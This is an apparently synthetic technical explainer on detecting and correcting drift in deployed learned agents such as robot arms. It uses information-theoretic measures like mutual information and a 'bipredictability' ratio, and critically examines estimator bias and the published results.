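# Detecting drift in learned agents and recalibrating them before failures accumulate

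## How a deployed agent drifts

A learned agent is a machine or program that chooses its actions by a rule it learned from data or trial and error, rather than one an engineer wrote. Its makers usually train and test it before deploying it. Drift is a lasting change, after deployment, in how the agent and its surroundings interact. For example, a motor weakens, the lighting in a warehouse changes, or a software update alters the scale of a sensor, and an agent that worked well in March works badly in June. Researchers study how to detect drift early, find where it began, and correct it without retraining the agent from scratch. Some use measures from information theory, hoping these will change before performance falls.

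### The loop of observation, action and outcome

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from numerical feedback. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard model. At each time step, the agent chooses an action based on the state of its environment. The environment then moves to a new state and produces a numerical reward. The goal of training is to maximize the expected sum of rewards, with later rewards counting for less.

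The policy is the learned rule in this loop. *Detecting Model Drifts in Non-Stationary Environment Using Edit Operation Measures* (Lee and Shim, 2025) writes it as π(a|s), the probability of choosing action a in state s. A real agent rarely has access to the full state, only to camera images and sensor readings, so here S is the observation before an action, A is the action, and S' is the observation that follows. An episode is one run of the task, from its start to success, failure or a time limit.

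Reid, Hafez and Nazeri (2025), in *Mutual Information Tracks Policy Coherence in Reinforcement Learning*, trained a robot arm to reach for a target. Each action moved the hand a small distance along three axes, and an episode ended when the hand came within 0.1 units of the target or after 500 steps. Episodes took about 450 steps early in training and about four by the end. Suppose the arm also had to grip parts, using a gripper with soft pads that wear down. At first, closing the gripper on a part would hold it. Some months later, the same command on the same part would sometimes let it slip.

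Grippers and their sensors ordinarily wear with use. *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping* (2016) describes about 800,000 grasp attempts made over two months by between 6 and 14 real robot arms, whose grippers wore unevenly enough to end up visibly different in shape. *MagicGripper* (2025), which presents a gripper with a built-in sense of touch, reports that the gripper's sensing declined progressively with contact and advises against exceeding 32,000 interactions. A gripper making one contact every ten seconds would reach that limit in less than four days of continuous work.

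### Why a frozen policy can still behave differently

A frozen policy is one whose weights no longer change. Given the same input it produces the same action, or the same probabilities over actions. What the arm does over a day depends on more than that, as the probability of a single step shows:

p(s, a, s') = p(s) · π(a|s) · p(s'|s, a)

Freezing the policy holds only the middle factor constant. Wear changes the last factor, since the same grip now leads to a different outcome. The first factor soon changes too, because a slipped part leaves the arm facing scenes it rarely saw in training, where it takes actions it rarely took before. Drift is a lasting change in this joint distribution compared with a reference period, whether it begins in the environment or in the agent's own body and software.

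*Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) models physical degradation by giving each joint a health value h between 0 and 1 and multiplying the commanded action by h. At h = 0.6, the joint executes only 60% of the commanded action, and the policy receives no direct signal of the shortfall.

*Self-Adaptive VLA for Robust Robot Deployment* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested how constant joint offsets affect vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot motion. The tests used real arms in four tasks that need precise grasping and insertion. Average success fell from 88.8% to 7.5% when the joints moved to slightly wrong positions, and to 5.0% when the joint encoders, the sensors that measure joint angles, had the wrong zero point, even though each run allowed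 up to six attempts. With a wrong zero point, the error in the reading cancels the error in the movement, so the joint readings look exactly as they did in training and only the camera images show the fault. These policies also have little or no memory, so five failures in a row do not change the sixth attempt. The tests applied the offsets at full size, on tasks with little tolerance for error, so the figures show how far a frozen policy's success can fall but not how quickly wear would cause that fall.

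Even small differences between robots of the same design can make a policy perform worse. *Physical Atari* (2026) trained robots to play Atari games, then moved each policy to another robot body of the same design. Performance was measurably worse on all six games. In Pong, the paddle moved the right way but narrowly missed the ball.

An agent with a frozen policy can also drift if the system around it keeps a changing memory. One baseline in *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment* (2026) kept its policy fixed and adapted only its memory. It succeeded in 61% of its deployment trials, but in 6% of held-out trials that started from the memory saved at the end of deployment. The comparison used one run per task, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

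### Agents that keep learning

When an agent keeps learning in deployment, its policy π(a|s) becomes a second source of change. This often helps. Continued learning on the new body improved the Atari-playing policies. *Fault-Tolerant Control of Degrading Systems with On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a controller for an aircraft's fuel valves that kept learning as faults accumulated. On average, its performance declined more slowly than that of two fixed valve settings.

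An agent that keeps learning after deployment generates its own training data. A bad update leads to bad actions, and the next update learns from their results. According to *Calibrated Partial Resets* (2026), small instabilities can compound in this way until the policy collapses. The paper's tests used a simulated walking task called SlipperyAnt, with 400 million steps and 15 random seeds. Training with the standard optimiser Adam collapsed and ended with a mean return below zero. Only the paper's own method avoided collapse on every seed.

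Another, less noticeable failure is loss of plasticity, in which a deep reinforcement-learning agent gradually loses the ability to learn from new data. An affected agent may stop following a drift that it would have followed a month earlier. Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) study this problem in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* and note that its causes remain unclear.

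Continued learning also makes monitoring harder. Healthy learning changes the joint distribution too, so the monitor's baseline, the set of values a measure takes while the agent works normally, goes out of date even when nothing is wrong.

### Sudden, gradual and recurring drift

The usual names for patterns of drift come from work on prediction models, where "concept drift" means a change in the relation between inputs and correct answers. These names also fit agents fairly well.

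Sudden drift replaces the old pattern at a definite moment. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) gives equipment failure and unforeseen weather as examples; for the arm, it would be a pad tearing off. Gradual drift happens over a long period, as when the pads slowly wear down. *Evolving Machine Learning in Non-Stationary Environments* (2025) gives the example of fraudsters who adapt their methods over months. Many authors would call pad wear "incremental" because it passes through intermediate stages instead of alternating between an old pattern and a new one. *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022) notes that others treat incremental drift as a kind of gradual drift, and this section does the same. Recurring drift brings back an earlier pattern, as when fraud rises every year in the big shopping season. An arm in an unheated workshop might grip differently each winter.

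How drift develops over time affects what a monitor has to do. A torn gripper pad produces a sudden jump in the data. Slow wear can go undetected if the monitor keeps updating its baseline, because the baseline shifts as the gripper wears. And if the baseline contains only summer data, the first cold week will look like a fault.

### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy, written H, is the average uncertainty of a variable in bits: H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x). A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0. Mutual information, MI, is the number of bits of uncertainty about one variable that disappear on learning the other. For observations and actions, Reid and colleagues compute it as

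MI(S;A) = H(S) + H(A) − H(S,A)

where H(S,A) is the entropy of the pair taken together.

Suppose the target is equally likely to be on the left or the right, so H(S) = 1 bit, and the arm moves left or right. If the arm moves toward the target 90% of the time, whichever side it is on, then H(A) is also 1 bit. The two matching pairs each have probability 0.45 and the two mismatched pairs each have probability 0.05, so H(S,A) is about 1.47 bits. Mutual information is therefore 1 + 1 − 1.47, or about 0.53 bits. If the match rate falls to 70%, the probabilities become 0.35 and 0.15, the joint entropy rises to 1.88 bits, and mutual information falls to about 0.12 bits.

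| Movement matches target | H(S,A) in bits | MI(S;A) in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 1.47 | 0.53 |
| 70% | 1.88 | 0.12 |
| 50% | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| 10% | 1.47 | 0.53 |

The match rate fell by about a fifth, and mutual information by more than three quarters. An alarm's sensitivity depends on how large a change is relative to the measure's ordinary fluctuation. These percentages don't account for that fluctuation, so they don't show that mutual information is the more sensitive alarm.

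The arm in the last row of the table goes the wrong way nine times out of ten, yet it has the same mutual information as one that goes the right way nine times out of ten. Mutual information measures how strongly two variables depend on each other, not whether the agent does its job.

The match rate also depends on where the engineer records S and A. If a frozen policy acts on exactly the logged observation, its match rate for each observation stays the same even as the gripper wears. The rate can fall from 90% to 70% only if something interferes between the two recording points, such as noise on the sensor line after S is logged, or a weak joint if A is the movement the arm actually made.

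### Why reward can lag

Reward is a natural signal to monitor because it defines success, but one difficulty is that it accumulates over many steps. *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg and Mannor, 2021) recorded a fixed agent in HalfCheetah, a simulated running task with episodes of 1,000 steps, and found correlations between rewards that lasted for hundreds of steps. Neighbouring rewards therefore carry much of the same information, and a small decline takes longer to detect. A test on episode totals must also wait for the episode to end, and it cannot show when in the episode the reward dropped. Greenberg and Mannor built a test that uses the correlations between rewards. It detected deterioration faster and more often than the standard tests they compared it with, so part of the delay comes from how reward is summarised.

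Summarizing the reward doesn't help if the agent never receives it. A simulator can compute the exact distance from hand to target at every step, but on a factory floor the first score may be a count of rejected parts at the end of the shift. Kazemipour and colleagues give the example of a human supervisor who supplies the reward and then leaves. The task hasn't changed, and the supervisor would still give the same scores if present, but the agent no longer receives any.

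Drift also takes longer to show up in the reward when the policy compensates for it, as with the worn gripper. Suppose the policy tries again whenever a part slips, and the time limit leaves room for five tries. With new pads, a single closing holds 90% of the time; with worn pads, 50%. If the tries are independent, the arm fails an episode only when all five slip, so its success rate falls from 99.999% to 96.9%. An operator who counts successes would need many episodes to be sure of the difference. Meanwhile, the average number of closings per episode rises from 1.1 to 1.9. A reward that penalized each step would drop as soon as the extra closings began, so the length of the delay depends largely on what the reward measures.

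Better policies compensate more, which makes the success rate a weaker indicator of the machine's condition. Zhang, Wang and Zuo's joint-health method estimates the health of each joint from recent observations and actions and shifts effort towards the healthier ones. On a simulated drawer-opening task with damaged joints, it succeeded 72.6% of the time, against 59.6% for an ordinary policy. Compensation has limits, as the fall from 88.8% to 7.5% under imposed offsets shows.

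### From a stale evaluation to a correction

Tests before deployment estimate how often the agent succeeds under test conditions. These estimates are less certain than people tend to assume. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, points out that even twenty successes without a failure leave an upper 95% confidence bound of about 14% on the failure rate, assuming independent trials under a fixed protocol. The monograph also ties test evidence to a whole configuration, including the policy's weights, controller settings, firmware and calibration, and warns that changing any one of these can invalidate the evidence. Engineers know when they install new firmware, but they get no notice when a pad wears thin and the test report no longer describes the arm accurately.

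Recalibration is any correction that restores the fit between agent, monitor and environment, such as resetting an alarm threshold, re-zeroing an encoder or retraining the policy. Retraining changes the policy itself through further learning. The right correction depends on the cause. A loose camera mount needs repair and recalibration, according to *Physical AI*, while repeated failure on a new shape of bottle cap that the robot observes correctly may justify new demonstrations or a revised policy. Retraining after every deviation risks training the policy to compensate for a machine that is wearing out.

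In early retraining, a schedule, a forecast or a drift alarm triggers retraining before measured performance falls. Reactive retraining starts only after measured performance falls below a set level. In the gripper example, a reactive rule set at 95% success per episode would not trigger retraining until a single closing held the part only about 45% of the time.

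## Mutual information between observations, actions and outcomes

A monitor without access to reward can still use the log of what the agent observed (S), what it did (A) and what it observed next (S'). An engineer can compute the mutual information (MI) between any two parts of that log. The four combinations that describe the agent's loop are MI(S;A), MI(A;S'), MI(S;S') and MI(S,A;S').

### What the four quantities measure

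MI(S;A) is the number of bits that an observation gives about the action taken in response. It rises as the policy varies its actions more with what it observes. In a deterministic policy, the observation determines the action, so *Reinforcement Learning with Simple Sequence Priors* (2023) computes MI(S;A) as the action entropy H(A). A low value can have two different causes, since MI(S;A) is zero both for a policy that acts at random and for one that closes the gripper whatever it observes.

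MI(A;S') is the number of bits the action alone gives about the next observation. MI(S;S') is the number of bits the current observation gives about the next one, whatever the action, and it is high when the scene changes slowly. MI(S,A;S') takes the observation and the action together as the predictor. It splits exactly into two parts:

MI(S,A;S') = MI(S;S') + MI(A;S'|S)

The last term is what the action adds for someone who already knows the observation.

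The pairwise measures can fail to detect any of the agent's control. Suppose an arm stands at the left or right of a bench, and its two actions are "stay" and "switch sides". If position and action are independent, and both options are equally likely for each, neither the starting position nor the action alone gives any information about where the arm ends up, so MI(S;S') and MI(A;S') are both zero. Position and action together determine the outcome, so MI(S,A;S') is 1 bit.

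MI(A;S') can also err in the opposite direction, staying large when the actions do nothing. If someone unplugs the motors, the policy still picks actions from what it observes, but the arm doesn't move, so S' equals S. MI(A;S') then equals MI(S;A), which may be large, and only MI(A;S'|S) falls to zero.

Researchers have mostly used these quantities to train agents. *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?* (2021) uses "forward information" to mean the information that state and action give about a later state, and warns that leaving out the action can greatly change what an agent learns to represent. *Deep Reinforcement and InfoMax Learning* (2020) uses the same quantity for states several steps ahead. In both cases, training aims to increase the value, whereas a monitor only checks whether it has moved from its baseline.

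### From a log to a number

The calculation by counting has five steps:

1. Log the triple (S, A, S') at every time step.
2. Sort each continuous variable into bins, so that every triple becomes three symbols.
3. Count how often each symbol and each combination of symbols occurs among the N triples.
4. Turn the counts into entropies.
5. Add and subtract the entropies, for example MI(S,A;S') = H(S,A) + H(S') − H(S,A,S').

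For the fourth step, if n is the count in a cell, the entropy is

H = log₂ N − (1/N) Σ n log₂ n

No entropy computed this way can exceed log₂ N, which it reaches when every entry in the log is different.

Reid and colleagues describe the state of their simulated Panda arm as the three-dimensional vector from hand to target. Dividing each dimension into 10 bins gives 1,000 possible states. They divide each action dimension into 7 levels, which gives 343 possible actions. The full table of triples has 343 million cells, and the training run supplied about 200,000 triples. The arm visits only a small part of the table, but many of the cells it visits hold one or two counts.

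The paper's results section gives a different definition, in which the state is the arm's current cell in a grid and needs no further binning. The difference matters because a good policy moves towards the target, so its action depends strongly on the vector to the target and much less on the hand's position alone.

Merging bins can only lower the true mutual information and splitting them can only raise it, so the measured value depends on the choice of bins. In a simulator without noise, where state and action determine the next state exactly, the MI(S,A;S') of the underlying continuous variables is generally infinite, and any finite value depends on the bin size as well as the agent. Two values are therefore comparable only if they were computed with the same bins.

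The same group met this problem again in a simulated running task. In *The Informational Cost of Agency*, Hafez, Reid and Nazeri (2026) sorted each of 40 variables per step into three equal-width bins, combined them by body part, and used windows of 300 steps. Four bins gave unreliable entropy estimates at that window length, and bins holding equal numbers of points gave flat, uninformative curves. If one leg's group holds three joint angles and three joint velocities, its observation alone has 3⁶ = 729 possible symbols, of which a 300-step window can contain at most 300. Hafez and colleagues leave a systematic test of bin counts and window lengths to future work.

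The engineer also has to choose which steps to count. To study learning, Reid and colleagues used cumulative windows, computing a new value every 5,000 steps from all the data so far. For monitoring, they used a sliding window of the latest 2,000 steps. A cumulative window is a poor monitor because after 200,000 steps, the latest 5,000 make up only 2.5% of the counts. A sliding window drops old data, but it still takes 2,000 steps after a sudden change to fill with new data. A shorter window responds faster but has fewer counts per cell.

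### The training run of the Panda arm

Reid and colleagues trained the arm for 200,000 steps with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy. They published these values, in bits:

| Measure | Start | Highest | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| H(S) | 3.39 | 4.44 | 4.44 |
| H(A) | 8.37 | 8.40 | 6.68 |
| MI(S;A) | 0.84 | 2.83 | 2.83 |
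| MI(A;S') | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| MI(S,A;S') | 3.15 | 3.46 | 1.93 |

The action entropy began close to its maximum, log₂ 343 = 8.42 bits, so the untrained arm used nearly all its actions about equally. It then fell as the arm settled on fewer actions, while MI(S;A) more than tripled. Reid and colleagues take this to mean that the policy's actions depended increasingly on its observations. They interpret the rise and fall of MI(S,A;S') as a shift from broad exploration to a small set of reliable movements.

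The first reading is plausible, but they overstate it. They conclude that the state determines almost two-thirds of the action choice because the final MI(S;A) is 64% of the state entropy. The share of the action that the state explains is MI(S;A) divided by the action entropy, which is 42%. The remaining 3.85 bits of action entropy correspond to about 14 equally likely actions per state, so the policy is far from the near-deterministic one they describe. Some of that spread comes from early random actions, which a cumulative window never drops.

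The second reading is harder to defend. H(S') had the same values as H(S), and subtracting MI(S,A;S') from it gives the uncertainty about the next state that remains once state and action are known. This uncertainty rose from 0.23 bits at the start to 2.51 bits at the end. If the arm had settled into a few reliable movements, the next state should have become easier to predict from state and action, but by these figures it became much harder.

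Reid and colleagues ran four random seeds, found the patterns "qualitatively identical", and gave detailed results for one. Some of their figures are also inconsistent. They place the peak of MI(S,A;S') at about 80,000 steps in one passage, within the first 25,000 in another, and at about 20,000 in a third. MI(S;A) grows from 29.8% to 37.3% of state entropy in their introduction, but the values in their table are 24.7% and 63.8%.

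Relying on one seed to measure mutual information is risky. *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Papadopoulos and Psannis, 2026) compared the mutual information between observation and action across three types of agent. It concluded that a value from a single run of a learned policy describes that run and not the algorithm.

### Why counting overstates mutual information

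A finite sample misses rare outcomes, so entropies computed from counts come out too low on average. To first order the shortfall is (K − 1)/(2N ln 2) bits, where K is the number of possible outcomes. Mutual information adds two entropies and subtracts their joint entropy. The joint table has the most cells and so the largest shortfall, and subtracting too small a number leaves the result too high. With K₁ and K₂ outcomes for the two variables, the excess is

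[(K₁K₂ − 1) − (K₁ − 1) − (K₂ − 1)] / (2N ln 2) = (K₁ − 1)(K₂ − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits

Neuroscientists have known about this upward bias for decades because brain recordings are short. Treves and Panzeri, in *The Upward Bias in Measures of Information Derived from Limited Data Samples*, calculated the average bias as a series in the inverse of the sample size. Bâ (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information*, derived the formula above in natural units (without the ln 2) for independent samples and a fixed set of outcomes.

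Reid and colleagues applied no correction, but they did report how many distinct states and actions appeared in their 2,000-step monitoring windows. Putting those counts into the formula gives a rough idea of the bias. This is a calculation from their figures, not one they made. Before they added noise to the frozen agent, a window held about 27 states and 150 actions:

(26 × 149) / (2 × 2,000 × 0.693) ≈ 1.4 bits

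Because of bias in the estimate, an agent whose actions were unrelated to its observations would still score about 1.4 bits of mutual information, half the 2.83 bits the arm reached in training. Under noise, the number of distinct actions fell to about 61, which reduces the bias to about 0.6 bits with 27 states and 0.8 bits with 38, the two reported state counts.

These figures are rough because the formula is meant for well-filled tables, and a 2,000-step window leaves at least half of the 4,050 cells (27 states × 150 actions) empty. The formula also assumes that every action can occur in every state. A policy that uses only a few actions in each state has fewer possible cells and therefore a smaller bias. However, successive steps of a robot arm are similar, so 2,000 of them carry less information than 2,000 independent samples, which tends to increase the bias.

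A monitor can use a biased estimate if the bias stays constant. For independent variables with these counts, the standard approximation puts the random spread of the estimate at only about 0.03 bits, so the 1.4-bit bias is nearly constant. The baseline has the same bias, so it cancels in the comparison as long as the window length and the number of cells in use stay the same. It may not cancel if drift changes how many actions the agent uses. By the formula, going from 150 actions to 61 lowers the estimate by 0.6 to 0.8 bits even if the true dependence between state and action hasn't changed.

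In the experiment, MI(S;A) changed by less than 0.06 bits when the action count fell. Either the true dependence rose enough to offset the fall in bias, or the formula overstates the bias for this policy. The published figures are not enough to distinguish these explanations, but a shuffled baseline for each window would have helped.

### Whether bias could produce the rise and fall

In a cumulative window, N grows from 5,000 to 200,000, so the upward bias shrinks by a factor of about forty if the number of cells stays the same. This would lower the MI(S;A) estimate over time, but the reported estimate rises. With all 343 actions in use and 5,000 steps, 18 occupied state bins would be enough to produce the entire starting value of 0.84 bits by chance. With the same bins and actions, the bias at 200,000 steps is about 0.02 bits. The growth in MI(S;A) is therefore not an effect of sample size,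 and the true growth was probably larger than the 238% Reid and colleagues report. The 19% rise in MI(A;S') may also understate the true increase for the same reason.

Estimates of MI(S,A;S') are more vulnerable to error from limited samples, because the predictor is a state-action pair and there are many more pairs than states. Hernández and Samengo (2019), in *Estimating the Mutual Information between two Discrete, Asymmetric Variables with Limited Samples*, study the general case, in which one variable has many rarely seen values and the other has few. Estimating probabilities from raw counts then badly underestimates how uncertain the second variable is given the first. A state-action pair that occurs once has only one recorded successor, so the next state looks perfectly predictable. A pair that occurs twice can show at most 1 bit of uncertainty, whatever the true uncertainty is.

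The published entropies are enough to work out how strong this effect was at the start. The joint entropy of state and action was 3.39 + 8.37 − 0.84 = 10.92 bits. The entropy of the triples can't exceed log₂ 5,000 = 12.29 bits. Therefore

MI(S,A;S') ≥ 10.92 + 3.39 − 12.29 ≈ 2.0 bits

If the starting values come from the first 5,000-step window, the result for that window could not have been below 2.0 bits with those entropies, however the arm behaved. The final value of 1.93 bits is below that floor, so the first window could not have produced it even if the arm's movements had been as unpredictable then as they were later. With the approximate entropies that Reid and colleagues give for step 25,000, the floor drops to about 0.6 bits, and by the end there is none.

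Bias can also explain the rise. When most pairs are rare, the estimate is just below its upper bound, H(S'). That bound rose from 3.39 to about 4.2 bits over the first 25,000 steps as the arm reached new parts of its workspace, and the estimate would have risen with it. As pairs began to recur, the estimate would have started to reflect the uncertainty about their successors and fallen. This process would likely produce a rise followed by a fall even if the arm's dynamics never changed.

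Other explanations are possible. The paper doesn't explain how the jump from the end of one episode to the start of the next was logged. If these unpredictable jumps were logged as ordinary transitions, they went from about one transition in 450 to about one in four as episodes got shorter. That would cause a real but uninteresting drop in MI(S,A;S'). Longer movements per step, late in training, could do the same. A cumulative curve can't separate these explanations from a change in strategy. *Bias-free estimation of information content in temporally sparse neuronal activity* recommends designing experiments so that the compared data sets have similar sample sizes. Using equal windows from early and late training would have been a simple way to do that here.

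Cumulative windows can also inflate mutual information by pooling periods in which the states and actions were distributed differently, and more data doesn't fix this. Suppose that in the first half of training an agent sees state 1 in 90% of steps and takes action x in 90%, with no link between the two. In the second half, it sees state 2 in 90% of steps and takes action y in 90%, again with no link. Mutual information is zero in each half. In the pooled data, state 1 with action x and state 2 with action y together make up 82% of steps, and mutual information is 0.32 bits. Some of the final MI(S;A) of 2.83 bits may come from this effect, since the arm's states and actions both changed during training.

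### Corrections and shuffled baselines

The remedy that needs the least computation is to subtract the first-order term. Bâ proves that this leaves the estimate's large-sample distribution unchanged, so it removes bias without adding variance. K is hard to choose because the number of occupied bins is usually too low and the number of possible bins far too high. *Estimating Mutual Information* also notes that the first correction term often isn't enough.

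Quadratic extrapolation avoids the choice of K. As *Interpreting higher-order dependence in multimorbidity using cohort data* describes it, the analyst computes the estimate on the full sample, on a random half and on a random quarter, then fits a curve in 1/N and 1/N² and reads off its value for infinite data. With those three sample sizes the answer works out to

(8 × full − 6 × half + quarter) / 3

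The large weights also multiply random errors in the three estimates. When samples are very small, the fit can fail.

*A toolbox for the fast information analysis* reports a test on simulated nerve-cell data in which plain counting became accurate at about 100 trials per stimulus for each possible response, and two corrected estimates at about three. In *Correcting for the sampling bias problem in spike train information measures*, Panzeri, Senatore and colleagues (2007) recommend combining a shuffling procedure with another correction, which they found unbiased with as few as one trial per possible response. If the arm's states are treated as stimuli and its actions as responses, 27 states and 150 actions need roughly 405,000 steps for plain counting, 12,000 for the corrected estimates and 4,000 for the combination. The monitoring window had 2,000 steps. Cutting each action into three levels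 per dimension instead of seven would leave at most 27 actions and reduce the requirement to about 2,200 steps for the corrected estimates and 730 for the combination. These figures apply results from simulated nerve cells to a different kind of data, so only their orders of magnitude are informative.

The estimator of Hernández and Samengo is well suited to MI(S,A;S'). It requires a well-sampled S' and enough data for some state-action pairs to recur, which happens when N is around the square root of the effective number of pairs. Even at the start of training, the arm's 10.92 bits correspond to about 1,900 equally likely pairs, so some should recur when N is around 44. The estimator also makes an assumption about how the successors of different pairs spread around their average, which a robot's sharply structured movements may not satisfy.

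A shuffled baseline estimates the mutual information that the same data would give if actions were unrelated to states. The analyst repeatedly shuffles the actions against the states and recomputes the mutual information. *Bursting Neurons in the Hippocampal Formation Encode Features of LFP Rhythms* uses the average of 100 shuffles to estimate the bias and treats a result as significant only if it exceeds the largest shuffled value. This takes about a hundred times the computation, which is still small for tables of this size.

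However, subtracting the shuffled average can overcorrect. Shuffling pairs actions with states in which the policy would never use them, so the shuffled table has more occupied cells and more bias than the real one. The toolbox paper reports that the information was severely underestimated for this reason. Shuffling is safer for testing whether any dependence exists than for measuring its strength.

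Significance tests based on shuffling also fail if the data drift during the window. Papadopoulos and Psannis tested this on transfer entropy, a form of mutual information that measures how much one series helps predict another beyond what the other's own past does. They paired learning agents from separate runs that had never interacted, so every positive result was false. With shuffling over the whole training run, the test flagged 100% of pairs in one game and 99.95% in another, against an intended rate of about 5%. The agents had all gradually reduced their random exploration, and shuffling destroyed that trend in only one of the two series. Shifting one series in time instead of shuffling it barely helped. Shuffling only within blocks of training time lowered the rates to 5.25% and 5.50%, but still gave 9.8% in a variant with four learners. A monitor therefore needs to shuffle within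 short stretches of the log whenever its baseline may contain slow wear.

### Estimators without bins

The best-known alternative to bins is the nearest-neighbour method introduced in *Estimating Mutual Information*, known as KSG after Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger. For each data point, it finds the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour in the joint space of both variables. It then counts how many points lie within that distance on each variable separately, n_x and n_y. The estimate in natural units is

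MI ≈ ψ(k) + ψ(N) − average of [ψ(n_x + 1) + ψ(n_y + 1)]

where ψ is the digamma function, which is close to a logarithm. If the variables are strongly linked, few points are close on one variable without also being close on the other, so the counts stay small and the estimate is high. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) describes the effect as an adaptive bin size: narrow where data are dense and wide where they are sparse.

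Researchers already use the KSG estimator on agents' data. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies it to transitions sampled from trained agents, with an extension for pairing continuous with discrete variables. *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators* (2025) uses it to score individual state-action pairs in robot data, after compressing the states and actions into a learned representation. *Information Propagation and Encoding in Solids* (2026) uses it as a compromise between histograms, whose results depend on the binning, and neural networks, which take a lot of compute to train.

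*Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman, 2025) reports that traditional estimators often break down beyond about ten dimensions in total. The reaching arm has nine, three each for S, A and S', so KSG is a reasonable choice. The running task of Hafez and colleagues has 40 dimensions. High dimension is also a problem with discrete data. *Information Estimation with Discrete Diffusion* (2026) tested a KSG variant for mixed data and found that it became less accurate as dimension and dependence grew, and that it overestimated a true value of 0.5 in very high dimension.

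Neural estimators train a network, called a critic, to tell real pairs from pairs matched at random. The better the critic can tell them apart, the higher the mutual information. A widely used version, MINE, has high variance. SMILE reduces the variance by clipping the critic's output but can overestimate high values. InfoNCE estimates can't exceed the logarithm of the batch size, which is 7 bits for a batch of 128. The largest value for the Panda arm was 3.46 bits, so that limit would not affect it.

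The more serious objection is that these estimators fail without any visible sign. Abdelaleem and colleagues add a rule for when to stop training, repeat the estimate on subsamples to check for bias, and report confidence intervals. On synthetic data with 500 dimensions, their protocol gave reliable results from as few as 256 samples, provided that a few hidden variables accounted for the dependence between the two observed variables. Robot data may well have this structure, since joints move together, but this has yet to be tested for monitoring.

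Neural estimators also need more computation than counting. Hafez and colleagues computed a new value every 50 steps, 991 times in each evaluation. Counting can do this with very little computation. With a neural estimator and the subsampling checks, an engineer would have to train several networks for each of those windows or accept far fewer readings.

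## Bipredictability, a single ratio for the whole interaction

The value of MI(S,A;S') in bits depends on the choice of bins. Dividing it by a total entropy gives a number between fixed limits. Hafez, Nazeri and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence*, divide it by the summed entropies of all three variables and call the result bipredictability:

P = MI(S,A;S') / [H(S) + H(A) + H(S')]

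They offer P as a general measure of how tightly an agent and its environment constrain each other.

### Forward and backward uncertainty

Two conditional entropies accompany P. Forward uncertainty, H(S'|S,A), is what remains unknown about the outcome once observation and action are known. It is high when the environment responds unpredictably. Backward uncertainty, H(S,A|S'), is what remains unknown about the observation and action once the outcome is known. It is high when many different observation-action pairs lead to the same outcome. The difference between them is the predictive asymmetry:

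ΔH = H(S'|S,A) − H(S,A|S')

Hafez and colleagues use P to measure how strong the coupling is and ΔH to locate where it fails.

Suppose an arm moves between the left and right sides of a bench on the commands "go left" and "go right". If the commands are random and the arm always obeys, the starting side S, the command A and the final side S' each have an entropy of 1 bit. The command fully predicts the final side, so MI(S,A;S') is 1 bit and P is 1/3. The command can be inferred from the final side but the starting side can't, which leaves 1 bit of backward uncertainty. The table adds three variants, and all of these examples are calculated from the definitions, not taken from experiments.

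| Case | P | Forward, bits | Backward, bits | ΔH, bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random commands, arm always obeys | 0.33 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Random commands, arm ends on the wrong side 10% of the time | 0.18 | 0.47 | 1.47 | −1 |
| Command is always "go to the other side", arm always obeys | 0.33 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Same movement as in the row above, but the log omits the commands | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### Why P cannot exceed 0.5

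Mutual information can't exceed the entropy of either side, so MI(S,A;S') is at most H(S') and at most H(S,A), which is itself at most H(S) + H(A). The numerator of P is therefore at most the smaller of H(S') and H(S) + H(A), and the denominator is the sum of these two numbers. The smaller of two numbers is at most half their sum, so P ≤ 1/2.

A loop reaches 0.5 only if observation and action fully determine the outcome and the outcome reveals both of them. The action must also be independent of the observation, and the outcome must have as much entropy as observation and action together.

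The limit applies to discrete variables. The entropy of a continuous variable can be negative and changes with the units of measurement, so Hafez and colleagues sort continuous data into bins before computing P. They also show that the quantum version of the ratio can reach 1 for two maximally entangled particles, though this doesn't matter in practice for a robot's log.

One figure caption in *The Informational Cost of Agency*, the group's later paper on HalfCheetah, divides by the joint entropy H(S,A,S') instead of the sum. That gives a different measure with a maximum of 1, which the arm in the third row of the table would reach. The paper's equation and proof both use the sum.

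### The "informational cost of agency"

Hafez and colleagues claim that an agent whose actions depend on its observations necessarily has a P below 0.5. They call the shortfall the informational cost of agency or, in another version of *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence*, an "informational agency penalty". As evidence, they compare a physical system that takes no actions with a set of trained agents.

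The physical system is a double pendulum, two rods joined by a hinge and swinging from a fixed point. Hafez and colleagues simulated it 600 times in two batches, one with equal masses and one with unequal masses, and sampled its two angles and two angular velocities 1,000 times a second. Mean P was 0.476 in the first batch and 0.473 in the second, and mean ΔH was about a millionth of a bit from zero. (The minimum they print for the second batch is higher than its mean, so at least one of those figures is wrong.) They attribute P's small shortfall from 0.5 to binning and finite windows.

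The agents were 21 frozen policies for the HalfCheetah running task, 11 trained with soft actor-critic (SAC) and 10 with PPO. In normal operation they had a P of 0.33 ± 0.02 and a ΔH of −0.56 ± 0.22 bits. Hafez and colleagues attribute the drop in P from about 0.48 to 0.33 to agency.

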